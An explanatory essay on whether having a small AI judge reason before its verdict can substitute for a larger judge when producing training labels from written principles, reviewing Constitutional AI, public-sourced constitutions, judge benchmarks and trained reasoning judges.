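# Can reasoning before judging replace a larger AI judge?

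## How an AI judge turns a written principle into a training label

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores another model's answers against a written standard. Developers use its verdicts in training in place of ratings from paid people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known method of doing this. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had a model pick whichever of two answers fitted a principle better.

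AI judges make mistakes, and small judges make more than large ones. Size here means the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and, loosely, the general ability that comes with them. One proposed remedy is to have the judge reason in writing before it decides. Whether reasoning can make up for size matters most to people who cannot run a large judge, such as a civic group that has collected principles from the public but has little money for computing.

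### From a prompt to a reward

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticizes its own answers in the light of a principle, and rewrites them. Bai and colleagues then trained a second model on the rewritten answers. The judge comes in at the second stage, which runs like this:

1. The researchers take a prompt from a pool of 182,831. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these and a language model wrote the rest.
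2. The model from the first stage writes two answers to the prompt.
3. A program draws one principle at random from a list of 16.
4. The program sets the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), as a multiple-choice question for the judge. Bai and colleagues call the judge the "feedback model".
5. The researchers read off how probable the judge makes "A" and "B" as the next word, and rescale the two numbers so that they add up to one.
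6. A preference model, which gives any single answer a score, learns from these labels. Bai and colleagues mixed in 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer.
7. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The rescaling in step 5 is simple division:

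label for A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 42 percent and "B" 18 percent, with the rest spread over other words. The label for A is then 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.7. This is a soft label because it records the degree of preference, while a hard label would record only the choice.

That degree matters in step 6. In the standard formula, which *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) also uses, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. A label of 0.7 moves that difference towards ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A label of 0.99 moves it towards 4.6, and a hard label of 1 pushes it up without limit. So an overconfident judge distorts the reward even when it picks the right answer. When the judge answered without reasoning, Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones.

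The judge is not used in step 7. Its random errors largely cancel out over 180,000 comparisons, but a consistent bias, for example towards longer answers, passes into the preference model and then into the reward.

### The two prompt formats

Bai and colleagues ask the judge the question in two ways. In the simpler one, the judge writes nothing first, and the label comes straight from its next-word probabilities. In the other, the judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought.

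| Part of the set-up | Direct verdict | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Model used as judge | A pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text | A model with further training, from human feedback, to be helpful |
| Examples placed first | Sample questions in the same format | Sample questions with hand-written reasoning |
| Body of the prompt | The conversation, one principle, answers (A) and (B) | The same, worded as a user's request |
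| Last words of the prompt | "The answer is:" | "Let's think step-by-step:" |
| What the judge then writes | Nothing; the probabilities of "A" and "B" are enough | Its reasoning, which usually names the better answer |

The judge usually picks a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues forced them into a narrow middle range before training on them. The table also shows that the two formats used different models as judges, so a difference between the assistants trained with each format may not be due to reasoning alone.

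### Principles from the public

The 16 principles were Anthropic's own, and Bai and colleagues describe the selection as ad hoc. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public instead. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, though all had already heard of generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and, for each statement, multiplied the two groups' estimated shares of agreement. The effective cut-off for this product was 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other (0.72) would just have failed. The researchers merged duplicates and reworded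 the remaining statements to fit the judge's prompt, so "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. The resulting 75 principles went through the same pipeline as Anthropic's own.

Anthropic did the training for Huang and colleagues. A town council or a patients' association would probably have to find its own computing power, and it would need a lot because each label requires another run of the judge. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) cites scholars who argue that even fully open models do not allow meaningful participation while a few firms hold most of the computing capacity. This general argument does not show what any particular group can afford.

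*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open language model of the same name, describes a charter of eleven articles that researchers wrote and then tested on a sample of 163 Swiss residents. Excluding neutral replies, an average of 97.3 percent agreed with each article. The judge that applied the charter was Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, less than half the 70 billion of the larger Apertus model. The national initiative behind Apertus could train a model that large from scratch but still economized on judging, and a civic group would have to economize far more.

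### What makes a principle hard to apply

Some principles are easy for an AI judge of any size to apply. Others are nuanced because they combine many rules, use terms that need interpreting, or divide reasonable people. Suppose a public consultation produces a principle that does all three: "Choose the response that keeps children safe, respects their privacy and does not lecture parents." A mother writes that her fourteen-year-old son has become withdrawn, and asks how she can read his messages. Answer A explains how to install a monitoring app secretly and lists warning signs to look for. Answer B suggests talking to him first, warns that secret monitoring could make him trust her less, and recommends the app only if there are signs of danger.

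The principle contains three rules and there are two answers, so the judge must make six checks before it can weigh one answer against the other. A judge that attends only to privacy will pick B and may not notice that B could count as a lecture. Writing down the checks one by one could plausibly prevent such omissions. Real principles also combine several requirements. One item on the list that Huang and colleagues compiled calls for the response that is most kind, honest, objective and helpful. The Swiss judge's prompt included the whole charter, which is more than two pages long and has three to nine clauses per article.

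The wording of a principle can also be ambiguous. It is unclear from the principle whether B's warning about trust is a lecture or useful information, so a judge can work through every rule in order and still misread the word "lecture". The public's list has many such terms, including "least scary", "most acceptable" and "most worthwhile". Professionally drafted rules can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts, while a model ranked the same answers according to the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that one of its rules, that models should generally fulfill requests from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, can be read in many ways that would produce different rankings.

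Even if the judge has checked every rule and the group has defined "lecture", some participants will still hold that a parent's duty to protect a fourteen-year-old comes before his privacy, and others will hold the reverse. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a constitution openly record such cases by marking each provision as settled, contested, or underdetermined (deliberately left to be worked out in use). To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to a recognizable group of people rather than to scattered individuals, and concern values rather than facts. For a pair of answers like this one, more reasoning cannot uncover a right answer, because the group itself does not have one, and it is not obvious what a correct label would be. If participants split 60 to 40 in favor of B, a label of 0.4 for A arguably represents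 them better than a confident choice of either answer.

Public consultations filter out some of this disagreement before a judge sees it. Huang and colleagues' cut-off removed both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is fair, although the cut-off was stricter than a simple majority because it required broad support in both opinion groups. But filtering statements cannot catch a dispute that appears only when someone applies them. Nearly everyone favors safety, privacy and an absence of lecturing, so the invented principle would probably pass the vote, and people would start to disagree when they applied it to the mother's question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how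 to carry it out. They also left trade-offs between principles to the model. In OpenAI's exercise, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Kinds of judge

A reasoning judge writes a chain of thought before its verdict. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step, as Bai and colleagues did, produces one without further training. The newer method is to use a model trained to reason, typically with reinforcement learning that rewards chains of thought ending in a correct answer. OpenAI's ranker, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, is of this newer type. Results for one type may not hold for the other, because prompting can only draw on ability that a small model already has, while training may add some.

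A judge can compare two answers and pick one (pairwise) or grade a single answer (pointwise). *Apertus* used both. Qwen3-32B first graded each answer from 1 to 9, with instructions to reply with only the number and no reasoning. *Apertus* then averaged the nine possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so an even split between 7 and 8 became 7.5. Pairwise judging did slightly better in *Apertus*'s own test, but ten answers make 45 possible pairs. To save computing, *Apertus* compared only the five answers with the highest grades with one another. The test was fairly easy because Qwen3-32B had produced the worse answers by degrading a good one step by step, so it shows little about how either method handles a contested principle.

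### Measuring how far reasoning closes the gap

Four public test sets supply much of the evidence on judges:

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in its core sections on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50 percent.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25 percent.
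- JudgeBench pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
- LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell an answer that follows the instruction from one that merely looks good; RewardBench borrows 419 of its pairs.

All four sets depend on answers that someone can show to be better or worse. Malik and colleagues kept their safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. High scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge applies principles that people disagree about.

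To compare the effect of reasoning with the effect of size, it helps to have a single number. The gap closed is the share of the accuracy difference between a small and a large judge that reasoning recovers for the small one:

gap closed = (small with reasoning − small direct) / (large − small direct)

If a small judge is right 60 percent of the time when it answers directly and 70 percent when it reasons, and a large judge is right 80 percent of the time, then reasoning closes 10/20, or half, of the gap. A value of 1 means that the small judge has matched the large one, and a negative value means that reasoning made it less accurate. Correcting the scores for lucky guesses doesn't change the result, because the correction scales both differences equally. When the small judge's direct accuracy is close to the large judge's, the divisor is small and a handful of questions can change the result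 substantially.

The share of the gap closed also depends on whether the large judge reasons. If the 80 percent in the example was its direct score, and reasoning raises it to 90, the share drops from one half to one third, even though the small judge has not changed. A group deciding between a small judge that reasons and a large one that answers directly needs the one-half figure. Anyone who claims that reasoning makes size unnecessary has to use the one-third figure, because large judges can use reasoning too.

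## The view that reasoning can stand in for size

Some researchers think a small judge makes most of its mistakes because it has to answer at once, and that it would make far fewer if it could write out its reasoning first. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* and concluded that extra computation during judging "can rival the benefits of model scaling".

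The argument starts from the way a language model produces each word, which is by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers to get probabilities for the next word. A judge that gives its verdict directly has to do all its comparing and weighing in one pass, and a small model can do less computation in a pass. Each word the judge writes before its verdict adds another pass. The word also becomes part of the text the judge reads on the next pass, so the judge can use earlier results without working them out again.

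Applying the principle about children's safety, privacy and lecturing to the mother who wants to read her son's messages takes six checks, three for each answer. A judge that answers directly has to make and weigh them all in the pass that produces "A" or "B". A reasoning judge can write down that A's secret app fails on privacy, that A's list of warning signs counts towards safety, and so on through B, and then compare the answers with all six results written out. On this view, a small model can do any one of the checks but fails when it has to do them all at once.

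If that is right, reasoning should help most when a judgment has many parts, and it should help small models more than large ones, which can do more in one pass. It should help little when a judge lacks a fact or misreads a word such as "lecture".

### Early results in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues tested reasoning on 438 comparisons in which a judge had to pick the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. They had written 221 of these for earlier work. By the time of this test, models could get well over 90 percent of those right, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of the new pairs, the correct choice was a harmless, useful answer over an evasive one.

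The larger models judged significantly more accurately when they wrote a chain of thought first. Accuracy rose slightly further when the researchers averaged the judge's probabilities over five chains. The best judges, with 52 billion parameters, came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Reasoning helped large models most, which widened the gap between them and small models. This is a problem for the view that reasoning can replace size. The most likely explanation is that the small models of 2022 could not yet write useful reasoning.

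A second result fits the view better. Bai and colleagues also tried leaving out the self-criticism in the first stage of Constitutional AI, so that the model rewrote its answer straight away. With small models, the rewritten answers were less harmful when a criticism came first. With large models, the criticism made no noticeable difference. But rewriting is a different task from judging. The researchers also read samples from their largest model and found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals, so the benefit of writing criticisms did not depend on each one being accurate.

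The assistant trained on reasoned labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels. But the two kinds of label came from different models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the reasoning.

### One small judge with reasoning switched on and off

A cleaner test keeps the judge the same and changes only whether it reasons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports such a test, run in late 2026 with Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. In its "thinking" mode, the model writes a chain of thought before answering. Subramanian gave it the same grading instructions with this mode on and off, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, also with and without reasoning. The test used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, 419 from LLMBar and 300 questions from RewardBench 2. The last two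 columns apply the formula for the gap closed to these scores.

| Test set | Qwen3.5-4B direct | Qwen3.5-4B thinking | GPT-5.6 direct | GPT-5.6 reasoning | Gap closed, large judge direct | Gap closed, large judge reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 65.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 93.1 | 98% | 67% |
| LLMBar | 67.3 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 85% | 78% |
| RewardBench 2 | 72.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 122% | 82% |

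On JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 led the small judge by 18.8 points when both answered directly, and reasoning first raised the small judge's score by 18.4 points. On RewardBench 2, the small judge overtook GPT-5.6. Subramanian concludes that when a judge of this size answers directly, it falls short on hard questions of correctness mainly because it does not reason, and only secondarily because it is small.

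These results are remarkable for a group choosing between a small judge that reasons and a large one that answers directly, but they are less impressive as evidence that size no longer matters. When GPT-5.6 also reasons, it leads on all three sets, by 9.1 points on JudgeBench, 4.9 on LLMBar and 2.8 on RewardBench 2. Its JudgeBench lead is still about half of what it was when both judges answered directly.

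The percentages are also less precise than they look. The JudgeBench score of 84.0 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 to 88, which puts the share of the gap closed between 77 and 119 percent even if the other scores are exact. The direct scores combine both orders of presenting the answers, which cancels part of a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first or second. When the small judge answered directly, swapping the answers changed 43 percent of its JudgeBench verdicts. Subramanian ran the thinking version in only one order, so its reasoned verdicts might be just as unstable.

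Subramanian limited the judge to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per judgment. If the judge reached the limit while still reasoning, the program ended the reasoning and forced a verdict. This happened for 63 percent of the verdicts on JudgeBench, 26 percent on LLMBar and 42 percent on RewardBench 2. On LLMBar, 71 percent of the forced verdicts were right, compared with 90 percent of the others. A higher limit might therefore have raised the scores, but the judge probably reached the limit on the harder questions, and it could have got many of those wrong anyway. Even with the limit, a typical judgment took about two minutes on a shared laptop.

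Finally, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.6, and the service Subramanian used did not show which version of the model it was running. The table therefore measures how much closer reasoning brings a small judge to a much stronger one, but this gain cannot be converted into a number of parameters.

### Three sizes from one family

Jayarao and colleagues tested three judges of known size, the 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an earlier model family. Each judge was tested on RewardBench with thinking on and with thinking off, and saw every pair of answers in both orders. Of the four categories, thinking helped most in Chat Hard, which contains pairs where the worse answer looks good, and Reasoning, which is mostly mathematics and code.

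| Judge | Chat Hard, direct | Chat Hard, thinking | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, thinking | Extra computation (Chat Hard / Reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 70.3 | 1.7× / 4.3× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 1.6× / 2.9× |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.1 | 1.9× / 2.5× |

On Chat Hard, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with thinking on matches the 4-billion-parameter judge answering directly, and on Reasoning it beats it by almost ten points. If the larger judge also thinks, thinking closes only part of the gap between the smaller judge's direct-answer score and the larger judge's score: 42 percent on Chat Hard and 70 percent on Reasoning.

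With thinking, the smallest judge improved a great deal on Reasoning but stayed below the 50 percent expected from guessing on Chat Hard, partly because 7 percent of its reasoned verdicts there did not follow the required format. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain capacity before it can judge difficult pairs at all. This failure doesn't show in the formula for the gap closed, which gives 100 percent on Chat Hard because the smallest judge with thinking exactly matches the middle one without it, even though both scored below chance.

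Thinking rarely turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On Chat Hard, Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter judge was right only with thinking on 22.5 percent of items, and right only without it on 4 percent. For Reasoning, the figures were 16.6 and 1.7 percent. In the easy Chat category, the judge was right both ways on 93 percent of items, so thinking had little room to improve the results.

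Thinking added a modest amount of computation, partly because the totals include reading the prompt, which the judge must do with or without thinking. Averaged over the four categories, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points for 8.2 times the computation. Providing a reference answer written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took less computation and raised accuracy on Chat Hard from 60 to 70 percent, compared with 79 percent with thinking. A written rubric did better than thinking only in the Safety category, and only for the two larger judges.

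A group would also want a judge that is hard to mislead. Jayarao and colleagues planted misleading cues in a sample of 1,000 items and measured how often the 4-billion judge kept to its verdict:

- When the two answers swapped places, consistency was 83 percent without thinking and 91 percent with it.
- When the prompt mentioned that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, it was 87 and 92 percent.
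- When a teacher model had padded the worse answer to make it longer, it was 74 and 83 percent.

The thinking judge was also more consistent when the prompt named an answer's author (by 2 points), mentioned the author's demographic group (by 5) or added irrelevant remarks about volunteering at an animal shelter (by 5). The one clear exception was in Chat Hard, where the thinking judge was slightly less consistent than the direct one when the prompt attributed an answer to ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert. On the whole, this is good evidence for the view because it suggests that a judge relies less on surface features when it works through the content. The judge also gained about nine points on a version of RewardBench in 23 languages, which matters for consultations held in languages other than English.

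Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, provide the best support for the prediction that small models should gain most. They tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and ran 13 of them both with a 10-token limit and with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Within the Qwen3 family, reasoning added 8.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.9 at 1.7 billion and 0.3 at 4 billion, but lowered the score by about 1.5 points at 8 and 14 billion. Even for the smallest judge, reasoning closed only 39 percent of the gap to the largest judge when both answered directly.

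Those averages combine two opposite effects. Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, while reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general tasks. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71 to 95 percent. The prompt included the correct answer, so judging a mathematical solution mostly meant comparing two numbers, which left little need for reasoning. The general tasks are probably the better guide for a judge applying a principle from the public, because that judge has no correct answer to compare with, though the general tasks also have definite answers.

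### Checking one step at a time

None of these experiments shows that the improvement comes from splitting a judgment into parts. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its main test set, ProcessBench, has 3,400 solutions to math problems, and the judge must find the first step that contains an error, if there is one. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The judge either read the whole solution and wrote one chain of thought, or wrote a separate chain for each step. Solutions averaged between seven and eight steps.

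Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with no special training in reasoning, scored 45.0 when it judged in one go and 60.0 when it split the work into steps. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 61.2 in one go, so splitting the work closed 93 percent of the gap between the two models.

The step-by-step judge also wrote several times as much, so the gain might have come from the extra text alone. Kim and colleagues controlled for that by having judges read the whole solution eight times and take a majority vote, using roughly the same amount of compute. For QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, eight readings scored 76.8 and step-by-step checking scored 79.3. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the scores were 60.9 and 64.8. Step-by-step checking therefore has some value of its own, but repeated reading also produced most of the improvement over a single reading.

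A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model using both methods scored 82.8, while a 72-billion-parameter judge trained specifically to mark mathematical steps, without writing out any reasoning, scored 78.3. The smaller model was "distilled", meaning that its developers had trained it on text written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so some of the benefit of size had reached it through training. This need not matter to a civic group that can download such a model, but someone had to build the larger model first.

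A mathematical solution is also already divided into steps the judge can check. When the judge applies a principle against lecturing parents, it has to decide what to check, and it can choose badly. Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, which they list as a limitation.

### Training a judge to reason

Developers can also train a judge to write better reasoning, using a collection of comparisons labeled with the better answer. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches the label. The method is easy to apply to large collections because nobody has to write sample reasoning or mark the judge's own, but as a result the reward depends only on the verdict.

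In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to build DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. The judge first writes its own principles for the question, then uses them to criticize each answer, and finally scores each answer from 1 to 10.

The idea of self-written principles came from a small experiment with Gemma-2-27B, the base model for the judge. It got 59.1 percent of the Chat Hard pairs right without principles and 64.0 percent with principles it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 68.0 percent when the researchers had GPT-4o write the principles and kept only those that had led to correct scores. This filtering requires knowing the right answers in advance, but the result showed that a judge could do much better with suitable principles. The same changes made almost no difference on a test of following precise instructions.

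In the first of two training phases, existing models wrote principles, criticisms and scores for a large set of questions, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the new judge on the attempts that gave the best answer the top score. They threw out questions on which every attempt succeeded. For some questions they revealed the better answer in the prompt, and found that the resulting criticisms sometimes contained shortcuts to the known conclusion, especially on reasoning tasks.

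The second phase was reinforcement learning. The judge made four attempts at each question, and each attempt earned +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group. If three attempts are right and one is wrong, the average is 0.5, so each right attempt is 0.5 above it and the wrong one is 1.5 below, and training shifts the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong one. If all four are right, none differs from the average, so easy questions are of little use. Liu and colleagues also penalized the judge for drifting far from its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, the judge tended to collapse on some categories of question and show bias towards others.

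The trained judge can work on the same question many times. Each run produces different principles and so somewhat different scores, and a program adds up the scores. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, a "meta reward model", to predict which runs were sound, and counted only the half it rated highest.

Averaged over four sets of comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9 with one run, 71.0 with 32 runs, and 72.8 when a second model filtered the runs. An ordinary judge built on the same base model scored 67.8. GPT-4o scored 71.3, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a specialized judge more than twelve times the size of DeepSeek-GRM, scored 70.5.

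Voting across 32 runs raised DeepSeek-GRM's score only from 67.9, the average for single runs, to 71.0. If a judge is right 68 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 31 verdicts should be right about 98 percent of the time. Most of DeepSeek-GRM's errors must therefore recur from run to run, as they would if it misunderstood the question in the same way each time.

Liu and colleagues also compared their judge directly with larger ones they had trained. On RewardBench, voting across 32 runs of the 27-billion-parameter judge about equalled one run of a 671-billion-parameter judge, and eight filtered runs did better than either. This is the most literal case of reasoning standing in for size, but the larger model uses only part of its parameters for each word, so the difference in size is smaller in practice. The larger judge also had only one run, and it could presumably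 have gained from voting too.

Long reasoning was not enough by itself. DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length, did worse on a sample of 300 items than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had only been through the first phase of training. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues removed the self-written principles from DeepSeek-GRM, its score fell from 69.9 to 67.5, just below the ordinary judge. A civic group that wants the judge to apply the group's own principles has reason to be cautious, because the experiment does not show how well the judge would do with principles supplied by someone else, or whether it would add its own without saying so.

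Smaller judges can benefit from the same kind of training. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters by rewarding them for ranking two answers as the label did, with smaller bonuses for getting the scores nearly right. On a test set labeled by people, the 7-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 of 75.1, compared with 72.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 68.0 for the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning on labels. However, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human labels very slightly more often. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were largest in the subject areas where more of the questions needed reasoning. Adding a reward for longer chains of thought lowered the F1 by almost four points.

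Chen and colleagues changed both the training method and whether the judge reasons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) separates the two better. It trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters to reason, rewarding correct picks with +1 and wrong ones with −1. It also trained a second pair, from the same starting models and on the same data, to give the verdict directly. On RewardBench, the 7-billion judge scored 80.2 percent when trained to answer directly and 82.2 percent when trained to reason. The 32-billion judge that answered directly scored 90.4 percent, so reasoning closed only a fifth of the gap between the two direct judges. With sixteen votes per question, reasoning closed 45 percent of it.

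Nearly all of the benefit was in the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. There the small judge's score rose from 79.5 to 90.0, closing 92 percent of the gap. It gained less than a point on Chat Hard and lost almost five on Safety. Reasoning also lowered the 32-billion-parameter judge's Chat Hard score by four points. Jayarao and colleagues found gains of up to 19 points on Chat Hard, but their direct judges were general-purpose models that had not been specially trained to judge. A small judge trained to answer directly may also achieve some of the gains they credited to reasoning.

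## The view that size still sets the limit

One can argue that reasoning can't replace size because it draws only on the knowledge a model already has and the features it detects, and small models have less knowledge and detect fewer features. Writing out six checks helps a judge only if they are the right six. A judge that misses the deciding feature of a case will produce fluent reasoning that leaves it out.

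Answer A tells the mother how to install a monitoring app secretly. The app would also show her messages from her son's friends, who are children whose privacy the principle also protects. A small judge's reasoning may never mention the friends. It would then check A against all three rules but record only one privacy problem, which the useful list of warning signs might outweigh. Reasoning for longer might not help, because each new sentence comes from the same model and builds on earlier sentences that leave the friends out.

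Suppose, for illustration, that a judge notices the deciding feature in 60 percent of cases and guesses in the rest. Even if it reasons perfectly about everything it notices, it is right in only 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5), or 80 percent, of cases. To do better it has to notice more, which on this view takes a larger or better-trained model. The argument implies a capability floor, a level of ability below which reasoning does little good. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge that stayed near chance on difficult pairs even when it reasoned seems to be below that floor.

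The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that reasoning doesn't change what a judge notices. A judge that goes through a principle rule by rule may well notice something it would otherwise miss. Experiments can test this, ideally on judgments where the hard part is noticing what matters rather than calculating.

### Rating philosophical arguments

Some judgments of this kind come from philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected short texts that argue for a position in fields such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics, along with critiques of those texts. Experts rated 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on overall quality and on six narrower points, such as whether the claims are correct. The dataset (LMCA) is based on the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an objection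 to it is good.

One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. It fails because the first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a plain fact. The "ought" comes in with the second premise, and a critique that made this point received ratings between 0.95 and 1.

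Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9. It wrote a paragraph on each of the seven rating criteria and noted that the first premise "describes a belief", but still praised the critique for spotting hidden moral content. By this argument, we would expect this failure from a small model, but Claude Opus 4 is large. Cooper and colleagues also attribute the failure to too little thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, mistakes like this one.

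To score a judge, Cooper and colleagues take two critiques of the same text and compare the judge's ranking with an expert's. If the rankings agree, the error is 0. If they disagree, the error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so reversing a 0.9 and a 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 gives only 0.02. A tie gives half the error of a reversal. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, and the best judge in the original comparison, GPT-5, had 0.080.

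*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later paper by the team behind the dataset, compares direct ratings with reasoned ones. For direct ratings, the researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, for a single digit, then averaged the ten possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They could not get these probabilities from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so they turned off its extended thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight replies. For reasoned ratings, they averaged the ratings from three chains of thought.

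| Judge | Error, direct | Error, chain of thought | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |

Reasoning lowered Qwen's error by 0.0085, about 20 percent of Opus's 0.0431 lead when both judges answered directly. That is about 15 percent of the lead Opus has when it reasons and Qwen doesn't. Reasoning helped Opus more than Qwen, so the gap grew from 0.0431 to 0.0496 when both reasoned. On JudgeBench, by contrast, reasoning closed nearly all of the gap between the direct scores of Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.6.

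These results come from one small test, reported without margins of error. In the original comparison, the 95 percent confidence intervals were mostly around ±0.02, more than twice Qwen's gain, so the gain could be noise, while Opus's lead is probably real. Averaging three chains can lower the error by itself, so reasoning may have contributed even less. But Opus's direct rating is only an approximation, and without a parameter count for Opus, nobody can say how much of its lead comes from size and how much from better training.

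An earlier comparison also found little benefit. Cooper and colleagues matched ten models that used thinking with the same or closely related models that did not. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, and no change exceeded 0.015. But the models without thinking still wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison shows only that longer reasoning added little to shorter reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train thinking mostly on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. If they are right, a small judge might gain much more from reasoning after suitable training.

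### What training without reasoning achieved

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also provides good evidence that size was not Qwen's main problem. The researchers trained the model on expert ratings but still had it answer with a single digit and no reasoning. The training target was a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, so training penalized small errors less than large ones. This also stopped the model from splitting its probability between 0 and 1 to produce an average of 0.5.

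The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways. After three passes through the training data, the trained judge beat the original on every split. It closed around half of the gap to Opus 4.8, even though Opus wrote full chains of thought and had three attempts. On one split, the researchers trained for longer, and the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes and to 0.0532 after twelve, although the longer run used only 262 critiques instead of 343.

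Most of the improvement came from spotting bad critiques. In one test set, an expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen rated the 58 model-written ones 0.72 on average and gave 29 percent of them at least 0.9, compared with 10 percent of the 42 human-written ones. After training, it rated none of the 100 that highly. The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. The researchers had also chosen some of the model-written critiques because judge models overrated them, which may explain part of the gap between the model-written and human-written critiques.

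The researchers reworded the critiques to check whether the trained judge had merely learned to distrust a certain style, and the improvement remained. Results on Mandarin translations were less consistent, and the trained judge did worse than the original judge on two of the five divisions. Stopping training early may be part of the reason. In the longer training run, the judge's error on Mandarin fell further, from 0.0835 to 0.0547, on a division where it had already improved.

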